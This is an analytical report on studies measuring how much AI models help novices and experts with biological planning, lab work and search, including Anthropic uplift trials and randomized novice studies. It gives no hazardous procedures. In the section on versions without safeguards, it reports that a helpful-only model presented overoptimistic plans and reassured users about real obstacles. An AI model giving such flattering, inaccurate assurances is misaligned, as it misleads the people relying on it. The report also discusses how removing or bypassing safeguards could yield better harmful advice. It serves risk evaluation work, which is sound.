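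Even so, nobody produced a complete protocol. Anthropic had decided in advance to consider the result notable if the assisted group averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures, and the group averaged more than twice that. The best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures.

The groups in the table are also too small to reveal much about how the models rank. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people with the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have given worse advice, but the group using it had three days to spend their 16 hours, while the groups with Opus 4.5 had four. Chance differences between two groups of ten could also explain the gap.

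#### Trials without an internet-only group

In a second trial of Mythos Preview, ten biologists with doctorates used the model to write a detailed plan for a biological catastrophe. Anthropic looked for any plan that outside graders judged both substantially improved by the model and credible to carry out, but found none. Even the highest-rated plans had technical gaps, and the graders considered the results similar to those with earlier models. Because all ten biologists had the model, the trial shows what they could achieve with its help but doesn't measure uplift.

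For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic gave a similar task to five teams of three. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but reviewers who examined the plans closely found critical gaps in all five.

A third kind of exercise replaces the weapon with a beneficial project of similar difficulty. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using LLMs, used Mythos 5 to design a defence against an imagined crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams outscored every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. The teams took 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic considered this the strongest sign from any single test that the model could make up for missing expertise.

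Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with Mythos 5.1 and only partly reproduced the result. Two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams, although the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. With five or six teams per exercise, one unusually good pair can reverse the ranking. Both exercises suggest that the model narrows the gap between generalists and specialists. But neither included teams without AI, so the gap may already have been small on this task.

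*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the most recent results, which Anthropic obtained from Mythos 5.2 in two exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce its reports, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, released in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on the company's chemical and biological tests. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so graders still don't expect the plans to work.

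The 15 days for Mythos 5.2 and the average of 72.5 days for Mythos 5 come from different tasks, and both are graders' guesses about work that nobody did. They therefore don't show that the newer model helps less.

The newer exercises are also further from a controlled experiment. Anthropic now says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not cross Anthropic's higher biological threshold, but wants to know what result would have crossed it. He also doubts that this method will give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

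### Average plans, best plans and fatal errors

A rubric gives partial credit, which helps detect small differences but can make a plan look closer to success than it is. For example, a protocol could earn 90 of Anthropic's 96 points and still contain a critical failure, so that following it would produce nothing, the same result as following one that earned 40.

Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two automated tests of designing long virology procedures, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. But when it worked as an agent to write the protocol for the trial, every attempt contained three to five critical failures. The tasks were not the same, but a reader who saw only the high scores would have a very different view of the model.

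OpenAI and Anthropic handle this problem differently. In OpenAI's rubric, anyone who missed an early step got no credit for more advanced steps in the same category. This makes the score a better guide to success, but one early mistake can hide a lot of sound work. Anthropic reports critical failures separately from the points, so readers can see both.

The average number of failures does not measure how likely a protocol is to have none. If the 18 possible failures are independent and equally likely, a protocol from a group averaging 4.3 failures avoids each one about 76% of the time, and its chance of avoiding all 18 is 0.76¹⁸, or roughly 0.7%. At Anthropic's benchmark of 1.8 failures, the chance is 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%. A group could therefore reach the benchmark even if most of its protocols would fail.

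Errors probably cluster, because someone who misunderstands the procedure will get several steps wrong. For the same average number of errors, clustering makes error-free plans more common. A group with a worse average can even contain the only plan that might work. For example, if all ten plans in one group have four critical failures each, while in another group of ten, nine plans have five and one has none, the second group averages 4.5 failures against 4 but has the only plan without a critical failure.

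A benchmark's measure of progress can depend on whether it scores the average plan or the best one. Anthropic used the average in its protocol trial but looked for one credible plan in its catastrophe trial. Protocols written with Mythos Preview had fewer critical failures on average than those written with Opus 4.6, but the best protocol written with each model had two critical failures.

The best plan is closer to what matters for an attack but, like the best score in a human baseline, it tends to be better in a larger group. In the Mythos Preview trial, comparing the best plan from the twelve people with the model to the best from the six without it would favour the AI group even if the model made no difference. A fairer comparison would repeatedly pick six of the twelve at random and average the best scores from each pick.

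An attacker may also be able to fix a fatal error in a written plan. The participants in Anthropic's trials stopped after 16 hours, but an attacker could spend months revising a plan, ask an expert to check it or learn from a failed attempt. Whether they found the error would depend partly on their own knowledge, and an error that a trained biologist would fix quickly might stop a novice. In tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while others carried the mistakes forward.

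Anthropic notes that even a perfect protocol would leave a large gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out, because the procedure is difficult for experts to perform. Laboratory trials with harmless tasks can test that gap, but a planning study cannot.

### What the graders can judge

Rubric scores can reflect writing habits as well as understanding. OpenAI suspected this in its completeness results, because GPT-4 produces long text that is likely to include many relevant details, while people who search the web don't always write down everything they find. Some of the apparent gain may therefore have come from how much people recorded. In an automated test by Anthropic, Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a task where Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Anthropic attributed the drop to the newer model's shorter answers, which left out small steps that earned points on the rubric, rather than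 to lower capability.

Graders can disagree widely when they make a general judgement instead of checking off items. Anthropic asks experts to develop a harmful scenario with the model and then rate how much it helped, from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert). Of three chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1, two rated it 3 (comparable to a knowledgeable specialist) and one rated it 0, for an average of 2.

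Different standards may explain only part of the disagreement, because each expert worked on a different scenario and asked the model different questions. The person who gave a 0 may have had a harder problem or used the model less well. To separate these explanations, several graders would have to score the same plans independently. Anthropic used multiple independent graders for the catastrophe plans written with Mythos Preview, and the same graders rated every team in the crop disease exercise with Mythos 5.1. In OpenAI's study, the second expert confirmed the first expert's score, which gives less information about how far two specialists working independently would differ.

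Each opinion matters more when a panel is small. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers encourage Anthropic to run larger tests with people, develop new tests with third parties and conduct independent assessments of the risk.

Participants are less reliable judges than outside specialists because they may not recognise mistakes in an unfamiliar field. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where the user knew least, but one warned that they might think this partly because people miss errors outside their own subject. The same doubt applies to the teams that reported moderate to high uplift from Mythos 5 but wrote plans with critical gaps. The model may have taken them further than they could have gone alone, but how far cannot be determined from their reports alone.

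Seven of nine participants in the crop disease exercise with Mythos 5.1 said the task would have been impossible without AI, as did 27 of 32 in the two exercises with Mythos 5.2. None of the nine had tried the task without the model. Giving a few teams the same task and 16 hours without AI would have tested the claim directly.

### Refusals and versions without safeguards

A planning study that uses a public model tests the model and its safeguards together. That is the right way to measure what an ordinary user could get from the model today. But a low score doesn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge or refused to share it, and the score may be a poor guide to what someone could get by bypassing the refusals. RAND's result and the small gain among students in OpenAI's study are both ambiguous in this way.

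Anthropic found that refusals lowered the scores of the normal Mythos 5.1 in expert tests and uplift trials. It runs its trials mostly with a "helpful-only" version, which has its safeguards against harmful requests removed, to show what the model could contribute if those safeguards failed. This version is usually a snapshot taken before training has finished, because trials with people take a long time. Anthropic uses automated tests to check that the snapshot is about as capable as the model it releases.

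Removing safeguards doesn't guarantee the model's best performance. The helpful-only Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks. It also tended to present overoptimistic plans and to reassure users about real obstacles until they challenged it. Anthropic thinks these faults may be worse in the helpful-only version than in the released one. If so, someone who bypassed the released model's safeguards might get better advice than the trial participants did.

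## Assisted novices at the computer and in the laboratory

A written plan's score depends on an expert's judgment. Two studies from February 2026 instead gave novices tasks with checkable results. Zhang and colleagues mostly used questions with known answers, while Hong and colleagues used work in a real laboratory, where cells either survive or die. The novices in both studies had access to much the same models from mid-2025, but AI helped them far more at the computer than in the laboratory.

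### Eight sets of tasks at the computer

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 novices in two cohorts. Ten people, mostly from fields outside science, answered written questions over two months. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program in Python, and most did a single coding task. "Novice" was a loose label because it relied on self-reports. In a note on one question, a participant working without AI mentions drawing on past laboratory work.

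| Task set | What it tests | Number of tasks | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solving problems in virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory techniques | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Practical research skills, including the use of databases | 28 | 1.5 hours |
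| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| World Class Biology | Research problems with up to five parts | 20 | 6 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Programming for DNA work and laboratory robots | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | Designing a long virology procedure | 1 | 13 hours |

The ten people who answered written questions switched between working with and without AI from one task to the next, so differences in ability between them don't affect the comparison. But what a person learned from a model on one task could help them on a later task without it, which would make the uplift look smaller. The researchers randomly assigned each programmer to a single condition.

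The available models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Every half hour, participants in both conditions submitted their best guess and said how confident they were. They stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since the last guess.

Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices with only the internet. The largest gap was on one of the three ABC-Bench tasks, where AI raised the average score from 17% to 78%. On another ABC-Bench task, everyone scored zero. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* (2026) similarly concludes that models make some technical steps accessible to more people but do not yet automate the whole process. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also helped run the novice study.

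### What "4.16 times" means

The study's headline figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, not of accuracies, but anyone who knows the starting accuracy can convert it. For novices with only the internet, the adjusted accuracy was about 5%, so the odds of a right answer were

0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053.

Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.219 for novices with AI. To turn odds back into a chance, divide them by one plus the odds:

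0.219 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 0.18.

This agrees with the reported accuracy of "over 17%", allowing for rounding. The plain ratio of the accuracies is 17 ÷ 5, or about 3.4. With the same conversion and a starting accuracy of 5%, the odds ratio's 95% interval (2.63 to 6.87) corresponds to an accuracy with AI of 12% to 27%, or 2.4 to 5.3 times the accuracy without it.

The odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies are close here because right answers were rare. If novices had already answered half the questions correctly, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have meant a rise to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as accurate. On the ABC-Bench task where AI helped most, the average score rose by a factor of 4.7, but the odds ratio would be about 17. Researchers often report odds ratios because logistic regression, the usual statistical model for right-or-wrong answers, produces them directly, but readers need the accuracies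 to know how many more right answers people gave.

The low starting point also makes the ratio look more impressive. On three of the tests, an answer was right only if it included every true statement from a list and no false ones. Someone who tosses a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right about 6% of the time, and a longer one much less often. The internet-only novices' 5% in virology is therefore close to the bottom of the scale, where even a modest absolute gain produces a large ratio. The gain doesn't depend on this strict scoring, though. When Zhang and colleagues counted how many statements a person would have to change to reach the right answer, novices with AI were still closer at every stage.

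### Novices against experts

Four of the tests had results from experts, and assisted novices outscored the experts on all but molecular biology. On the virology test, the novices scored 28% and the experts 22%. Scale AI, the data company that ran the study with its partners, concludes that hours of using an LLM can in some cases approximate years of biology study.

This conclusion needs qualifying because the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, at least three times as long as the experts. The experts also worked without AI, so the study doesn't show how novices compare with experts when both use a model. Experts would be better able to notice bad advice from the model.

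AI improved the novices' judgement of their own answers, but they still could not reliably tell which were right. When people with AI said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for equally confident people without AI. A confident wrong answer affects only one question on a test, but it could waste weeks in a project with many steps.

### When the model does better alone

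On several tests, AI alone scored higher than novices using AI. On LAB-Bench, for example, a model alone scored 61% and assisted novices scored 42%. A novice could have matched the best model by pasting in the question and submitting its answer unchanged, so novices who scored lower must have picked a weaker model, asked the question badly or rejected a right answer.

Zhang and colleagues think participants were not getting the most out of the models. An automated analysis of participants' notes found that 83% had tried to check what a model told them, and about half were unsure which of several models to believe. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking a model's answer helps only if the person can recognise a mistake.

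Another explanation is that these tasks did not need a person. An expert had already written each question, included the relevant facts and, on most of the tests, listed the possible answers, so a novice had little to add and many chances to make the answer worse.

Both explanations fit the scores, but they predict different effects of training. If people can contribute something but use the models badly, trained novices should eventually outscore AI alone. If the AI doesn't need a person for these tasks, training can at best raise novices to the AI's score, mainly by teaching them not to interfere.

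The best evidence that people can improve on a good model's answers comes from Humanity's Last Exam, but it is too weak to show that novices do. Assisted novices scored 28% and the best single model scored 21%. This set had only 18 tasks, so 28% corresponds to five right answers. With four, the novices would have scored 22%, practically the same as the model.

The score for AI alone is the better guide to what a novice could achieve on questions like these, since the novice can copy the answer. That score has kept rising. SecureBio later found that an unreleased model outperformed every specialist it was compared with on the virology test. The score for AI alone is a much weaker guide to laboratory work, which a person still has to carry out.

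#### The task where AI made no difference

On Long-Form Virology, novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the main scientific paper behind the task. They suspect that participants therefore mostly had to read rather than search for information, which removed much of the help an LLM could have offered. One participant without AI similarly wrote that a model seemed less necessary here than on tasks that involved finding and summarizing information.

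If they are right, much of the uplift on the other tests may have come from finding the right source and making sense of it. Someone who already has the key paper, or a colleague who knows it, would then gain less from AI. But this was a single task with 15 participants. The researchers also accidentally left a required part of the instructions out of the human version, so they had to drop three of the ten scoring criteria for the last part. Two of the four models tested alone refused most or all of the questions and scored zero on those. The assisted novices therefore beat the average for AI alone, but this is weak evidence of what either the novices or the models could do.

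#### Did safeguards get in the way?

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, and conclude that the safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. The figure comes from an LLM that searched participants' written reflections for complaints about refusals, so it would miss anyone who met a refusal, switched to another model and never mentioned it. Many of the questions also concerned ordinary laboratory problems, which a developer may want its model to answer. The result shows that the safeguards rarely stopped people from working on these tests. It is weaker evidence about openly harmful requests, and the refusals on Long-Form Virology suggest that some models' safeguards did block certain requests.

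### Eight weeks in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether an LLM also helps novices with physical laboratory work. The 153 novices could attend 39 four-hour sessions, working alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody made anything dangerous.

Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. They had to find a method, choose materials from an inventory that included useless ones, and work out how to operate the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The LLM group used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that normally block some biological questions, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the result.

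The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is one person, which is little evidence that LLMs made people worse at the tasks.

| Task | Successes with the internet only (of 76) | Successes with LLMs as well (of 77) | Ratio of success rates (95% interval) |
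|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 59 | 63 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 42 | 53 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 14 | 12 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 | 14 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 | 8 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5 | 4 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The LLM group had more successes on four of the five tasks, but every interval in the table includes 1, the value for no effect. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells. Among the 64 people in each group who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 succeeded with LLMs and 40 without, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers made several comparisons and did not correct for this.

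People with LLMs also tended to complete more steps of the tasks. A statistical analysis of these step counts estimated an 81% to 96% probability that LLMs helped, depending on the task.

### What the pooled estimate leaves open

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a single statistical model. They assumed that participants differ in skill, that tasks differ in difficulty, and that LLMs have a similar, though not identical, effect on each task. The results on one task can then be used in the estimates for the others.

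For a typical new task of this kind, the model estimates that people with LLMs would succeed 1.42 times as often as people without them, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. It gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. If 10% of novices would succeed at a task using only the internet, the estimate implies that about 14% would succeed with LLMs, but the true figure could plausibly be from 7% to 26%.

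The trial therefore leaves open whether LLMs did nothing, helped a little or more than doubled the success rate. But it makes a very large average effect unlikely, at least for these novices and the models of mid-2025. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one. It also assumes that the new task resembles the five they tested.

The 1.42 estimate is for a single task, but a real project would consist of many. If a person had to succeed at three tasks in a row, and AI independently multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, the chance of finishing all three would rise by a factor of 1.42³, or about 2.9. The actual core sequence showed no such build-up, as the same model's estimate for it was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

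#### Why the trial was too small

Hong and colleagues planned for many more successes. Based on pilot work, they assumed that 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the LLM group would complete the core sequence. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates for the two groups, 12% and 27%, but still far more than the 6% or so who succeeded. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, an account by the organisation that ran the trial, notes that one or two lucky participants could change the main result.

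By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% with the same kind of one-sided test. According to METR, the original trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. At the same cost per participant, a trial with 500 people would cost about $6 million. Making the tasks easier or giving people more time would be a cheaper way to get more successes.

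### The Los Alamos pilot

An earlier, much smaller laboratory study gave a more encouraging result for AI, but it is weak evidence. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Their task, which took about three days, was to make bacteria produce a particular protein. Five had only the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1.

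On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, against one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt result at least this favourable to the AI group about a quarter of the time. The second attempts are harder to interpret because specialists briefly guided people who had got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap between the groups.

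The pilot is more useful for what the researchers observed. Volunteers using an earlier version of ChatGPT that could process video and audio repeatedly got instructions to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The o1 model did not have this problem, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that future studies should use tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, since otherwise there is little room for improvement. The core sequence in the larger trial met that condition, but almost nobody finished it with AI either, so the result was not very informative. Their advice to divide a task into stages that people can attempt independently of one another seems more useful. In the larger trial, participants had to keep cells alive before they could try to produce a virus, so anyone who failed at the cells could not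 attempt the later work.

They also argue that such studies should aim for detailed observation instead of statistical significance, because people and laboratories vary so much. Observation can show how a model helps or misleads someone. But a government or company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release also needs to know how large the effect is, which a study of ten people cannot measure.

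### Why did the gain at the computer not carry over?

The laboratory trial had too few successes to establish an effect, but that probably doesn't explain why its estimate is so much lower than the desk study's. The interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 2.4 to 5.3 in the desk study and from 0.74 to 2.62 in the pooled laboratory results. These intervals barely overlap, which suggests that the effect was smaller in the laboratory. The comparison is rough, though, because the participants also differed in background and in how much time they had. The laboratory participants had eight weeks to find what they needed online, and half of them came from biological fields. Most people in the desk study had no such background, and they had only an hour and a half for many of the questions. The extra time and experience would have made the laboratory's control group stronger, leaving less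 for AI to add.

#### Hands-on skill

A common explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people acquire by doing a task or watching someone else do it. A written answer may be correct and still not show a beginner what healthy cells look like. Participants' opinions support this explanation, since both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM.

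But the results for individual tasks don't fit this explanation well. The researchers had expected novices to find growing cells hard, because it depends on sterile technique and judging cells by eye, skills people usually learn from a mentor. Yet 55% of the internet-only group managed it. Far fewer people managed to assemble DNA, even though that task begins with a choice they could make entirely at a computer.

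Jia and colleagues at SecureBio think biosecurity professionals put too much trust in tacit knowledge. They point out that the term can cover any know-how an experiment requires, so it does little to show which skill stopped someone or how long that skill takes to learn. Their argument is based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on a trial, so it is informed opinion about how hard the work is.

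#### Wrong advice

Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models' suggestions for DNA sequences and materials were often wrong. People with LLMs submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet-only group, but requested the right ones at about the same rate. Quick but often wrong answers from the models could explain this.

The damage done by the bad advice is hard to measure because, as METR notes, someone has to go through hundreds of pages of conversation to find where a model went wrong. In their reanalysis for SecureBio and RAND, published in November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues simplified the problem by studying one decision. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a collection and a suitable method of joining them. This decision required no manual skill, and the researchers could check it in each participant's laboratory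 notebook.

Many people in the LLM group requested several pieces, of which only some were right, and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis still counted them as having requested the right materials, along with most of the group: 56 of the 60 who requested any. This step therefore looked easy, and since only 12 people went on to succeed, the obstacle seemed to be the physical work. Rodriguez and colleagues instead looked at what each person used in their last attempt.

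| What happened to the 77 people in the LLM group | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces of DNA | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 56 people, only 29 had the right materials when they began the physical work of their final attempt, so only those 29 could succeed. Twelve did, which is 41% of the 29 and 21% of all 56. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper estimate, because the people who chose the wrong materials might also have made mistakes at the bench.

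The reanalysis is good evidence that the physical work was not the only barrier, and that wrong choices at the computer stopped more people than the original figures suggested. But a lack of hands-on skill may still explain some of the failures, since 17 of the 29 people who made the right choices still failed. The counts also cover only people with LLMs. Fourteen people without LLMs succeeded, and explaining why the two groups did equally well would require knowing how many people without LLMs made the same mistakes.

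#### What newer models might change

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models recommend both the right pieces of DNA and the right method. The mid-2025 models also performed much worse on badly written prompts. This weakness matters more for novices than for experts, and tests like those in the desk study can miss it because participants could paste in a question that an expert had written in precise technical language. In the laboratory, novices had to work out what to ask and which details to include.

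The reanalysis allows a rough estimate of the effect of better advice. If all 60 people who requested materials had used the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, the LLM group would have had about 25 successes at assembling DNA instead of 12, a success rate about 1.8 times that of the internet-only group. This estimate is probably too high, because the 29 people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled at the bench. But it could be too low if newer models also help people get started or correct mistakes in the physical work.

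Even a gain of that size would be within the trial's pooled interval and smaller than the threefold gain in the desk study. It would also apply to only one of the three core tasks. The trial left out much of a real project, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one continuous process. Models may help with some of that work too, but the trial did not test it.

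Researchers could check part of this estimate without another eight-week trial. Choosing the DNA pieces and method requires only a computer, so they could give that task to new groups of novices, some with a 2026 model and some with only the internet, and count the correct choices. If nearly everyone with the model chose correctly, the remaining failures in a laboratory would be much easier to attribute to a lack of hands-on skill.

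## Finding answers on the web and in databases

Novices in the laboratory failed at some choices that a person can look up, such as which pieces of DNA to use. Search is also easier to test than a laboratory project, because a question can have one short answer that a computer can check. The main difficulty is giving people and models comparable access to the information.

### How a search agent works

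A search agent repeats a short cycle. The model writes a query, and the scaffold sends it to a search engine and returns the results. The model then reads a page and decides whether to follow a link, try another query, calculate something or answer. This takes few tools. According to *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory collected training examples for its Agents-A1 model by giving strong models one tool to search, one to read a page and one to run code.

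*Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes PaperQA2, a more specialised agent that searches scientific papers. It turns a question into keywords and splits the papers it finds into passages. A model then summarises the most promising passages and scores their relevance. The agent can also follow citations to and from a useful paper, draft an answer and search again, or decline to answer. When the researchers fixed the order of these steps, accuracy fell significantly. They think this is because the agent could no longer change its keywords after seeing how few relevant papers it had found.

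Keywords matter because the same thing often has several names. One paper may refer to "ALS" and another to "amyotrophic lateral sclerosis", and a search for one term can miss the paper that uses the other. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a tool that, to avoid this, writes up to seven queries per question for Europe PMC, a free search engine for life-science literature. The tool gives the model only the relevant sentences, because whole papers would fill up the limited amount of text a model can process at once.

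Searching databases requires more precision than searching the web. A vague web query may still turn up a useful page, but a slightly wrong database identifier can return the wrong gene. An agent also has to know which database holds the record, pick the right record from several with similar names, and extract an exact value.

#### One question, step by step

A question from GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, shows where people and agents can each go wrong. It starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for 21 January 2006, in which one astronaut looks much smaller than the other. The task is to find which member of the smaller-looking astronaut's NASA astronaut group had spent the least time in space by August 2023, excluding anyone who never flew, and to give that time in minutes.

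The picture shows Alan Bean on the Moon, with Pete Conrad reflected in his visor. Conrad joined NASA in a group of nine, one of whom died before he could fly. Among the other eight, Ed White spent the least time in space, at 4 days, 1 hour and 56 minutes. That makes

(4 × 24 × 60) + 60 + 56 = 5,876 minutes.

A person can see the reflection at once, but then has to look up eight flight records and convert the shortest into minutes. This is slow, and it is easy to misread a table or make an arithmetic mistake. An agent can do that part quickly, but it may mistake Bean for the astronaut in question. Bean belonged to a different group, so every later step would involve the wrong people. An agent that forgets the condition about never having flown will also give the wrong name. GAIA scores only the final answer, so a person or agent who makes any of these mistakes gets no credit for the question.

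### Three tests of search

| Test | Who the people were and what they could use | People's score | Model score at release | Later model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (2023) | Skilled people from other fields, with the web and over 30 minutes per question on average | 34% | 39% | 96.4% on the hardest subset (October 2026) |
| GPQA (2023) | Specialists in the question's field | 65% | 39% | The same |
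| GAIA (2023) | People checking the questions, with the web, who took 6 to 17 minutes | 92% | 15% | 69% (2025) |
| BrowseComp (2025) | Question writers answering one another's questions, with the web and up to two hours | About 25% | 51.5% | 86.6% (early 2026) |

GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote to be "Google-proof". *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the human scores. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. Outsiders who had half an hour with a search engine scored 34%. If people either know an answer or guess at random, these outsiders knew only 12% of the answers, because 0.12 + (0.88 ÷ 4) = 0.34, so searching helped them very little. The same calculation gives 53% for the specialists and 19% for GPT-4.

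Models passed the specialists within about a year, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon now has the top score, 96.4%, on LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results. That score is for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both checking experts answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. The specialists' 65% is for the full GPQA set, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

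Models usually take GPQA without a browser, so only the human scores reflect web search. The test still helps judge danger because it shows that a model can supply answers that a skilled person with web access would mostly fail to find in half an hour. It does not show what that person could find in a week.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that were meant to be easy for people. They need several simple steps, such as finding a clinical trial's enrolment on a government website. The human score of 92% comes from the people who checked the questions. When they disagreed about an answer, the researchers repaired or dropped the question. This improved the test but also removed questions on which people might have scored badly.

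GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools such as a browser) scored 15%, even though the researchers chose the plugins for each question by hand. By 2025 the best agents scored between 60% and 70%. *Beyond Turn Limits* (2025) lists Kimi Researcher at 69.0% and OpenAI's Deep Research at 67.4%. Scores depended heavily on the scaffold and settings. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% in one scaffold at a high reasoning setting and 37.0% in another without that setting, and the lower-scoring run cost more than three times as much. These agents are all more than a year old, so their scores don't show whether people still do better than agents.

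BrowseComp reversed GAIA's approach by asking for facts that are very hard to find but easy to check. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes two filters applied to its 1,266 questions. The question writers made sure that another person could not answer within ten minutes, and that ChatGPT and an early version of Deep Research failed. These filters lowered the scores of both people and models, so neither score applies to ordinary searches.

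OpenAI, which created the test, also had the question writers try one another's questions without AI. They gave up on about 71% after two hours. About 86% of their answers to the other 29% matched the reference answers, so people got roughly a quarter of all the questions right, compared with half for the finished version of Deep Research.

Anthropic reports 83.73% for a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent and 86.57% for a team of agents. Agents-A1, a much smaller model than the leading ones, reaches 75.5%. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its newer model, claims the state of the art in browsing. Agents are therefore far ahead of people given two hours for this kind of search, partly because agents don't get bored after many failed searches.

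### Papers, databases and DNA sequences

LAB-Bench tests whether a model can look things up as a working biologist would. LitQA2, its set of literature questions, covers minor findings that appear in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract. Skarlinski and colleagues recruited nine people who had or were studying for a doctorate in biology or a related science, and gave them about a week to answer a share of the questions. They could use any online tool and their institutions' journal subscriptions, and they earned $3 to $12 per question depending on performance.

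People answered 67.7% of the questions correctly and PaperQA2 answered 66.0%, which is not a significant difference. But the agent made far fewer mistakes. People were right in 73.8% of the answers they gave, so they must have answered about 92% of the questions and got about 24% of the full set wrong. PaperQA2 declined to answer more than a fifth of the questions and got only about 12% of the full set wrong. The researchers call PaperQA2's precision "superhuman". However, the payment encouraged people to get as many right answers as possible, so they had good reason to guess when unsure. A penalty for wrong answers would have made the comparison fairer.

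Experts have a much clearer lead in databases and DNA sequences. *EMBL AI Librarian* reports these LAB-Bench scores:

| Questions about | Experts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | GPT-5.4 without sources | GPT-5.4 with literature search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases | 74.8% | 12.8% | 37.5% | 36.2% |
| DNA and protein sequences | 78.9% | 51.5% | 52.5% | 63.8% |
| Faults in laboratory procedures | 79.0% | 48.0% | 69.4% | 73.1% |
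| Planning DNA cloning | 60.0% | 28.0% | 42.4% | 45.5% |

Literature search did not help with the database questions, because papers rarely contain the particular record needed. GPT-5.4 could read papers in this test but could not query the databases, so its score of 36% does not fairly measure a model with the right tools. Experts also need database access to answer these questions. Novices cannot replace experts here, because novices with AI did worse than a model alone on the LAB-Bench questions that Zhang and colleagues used.

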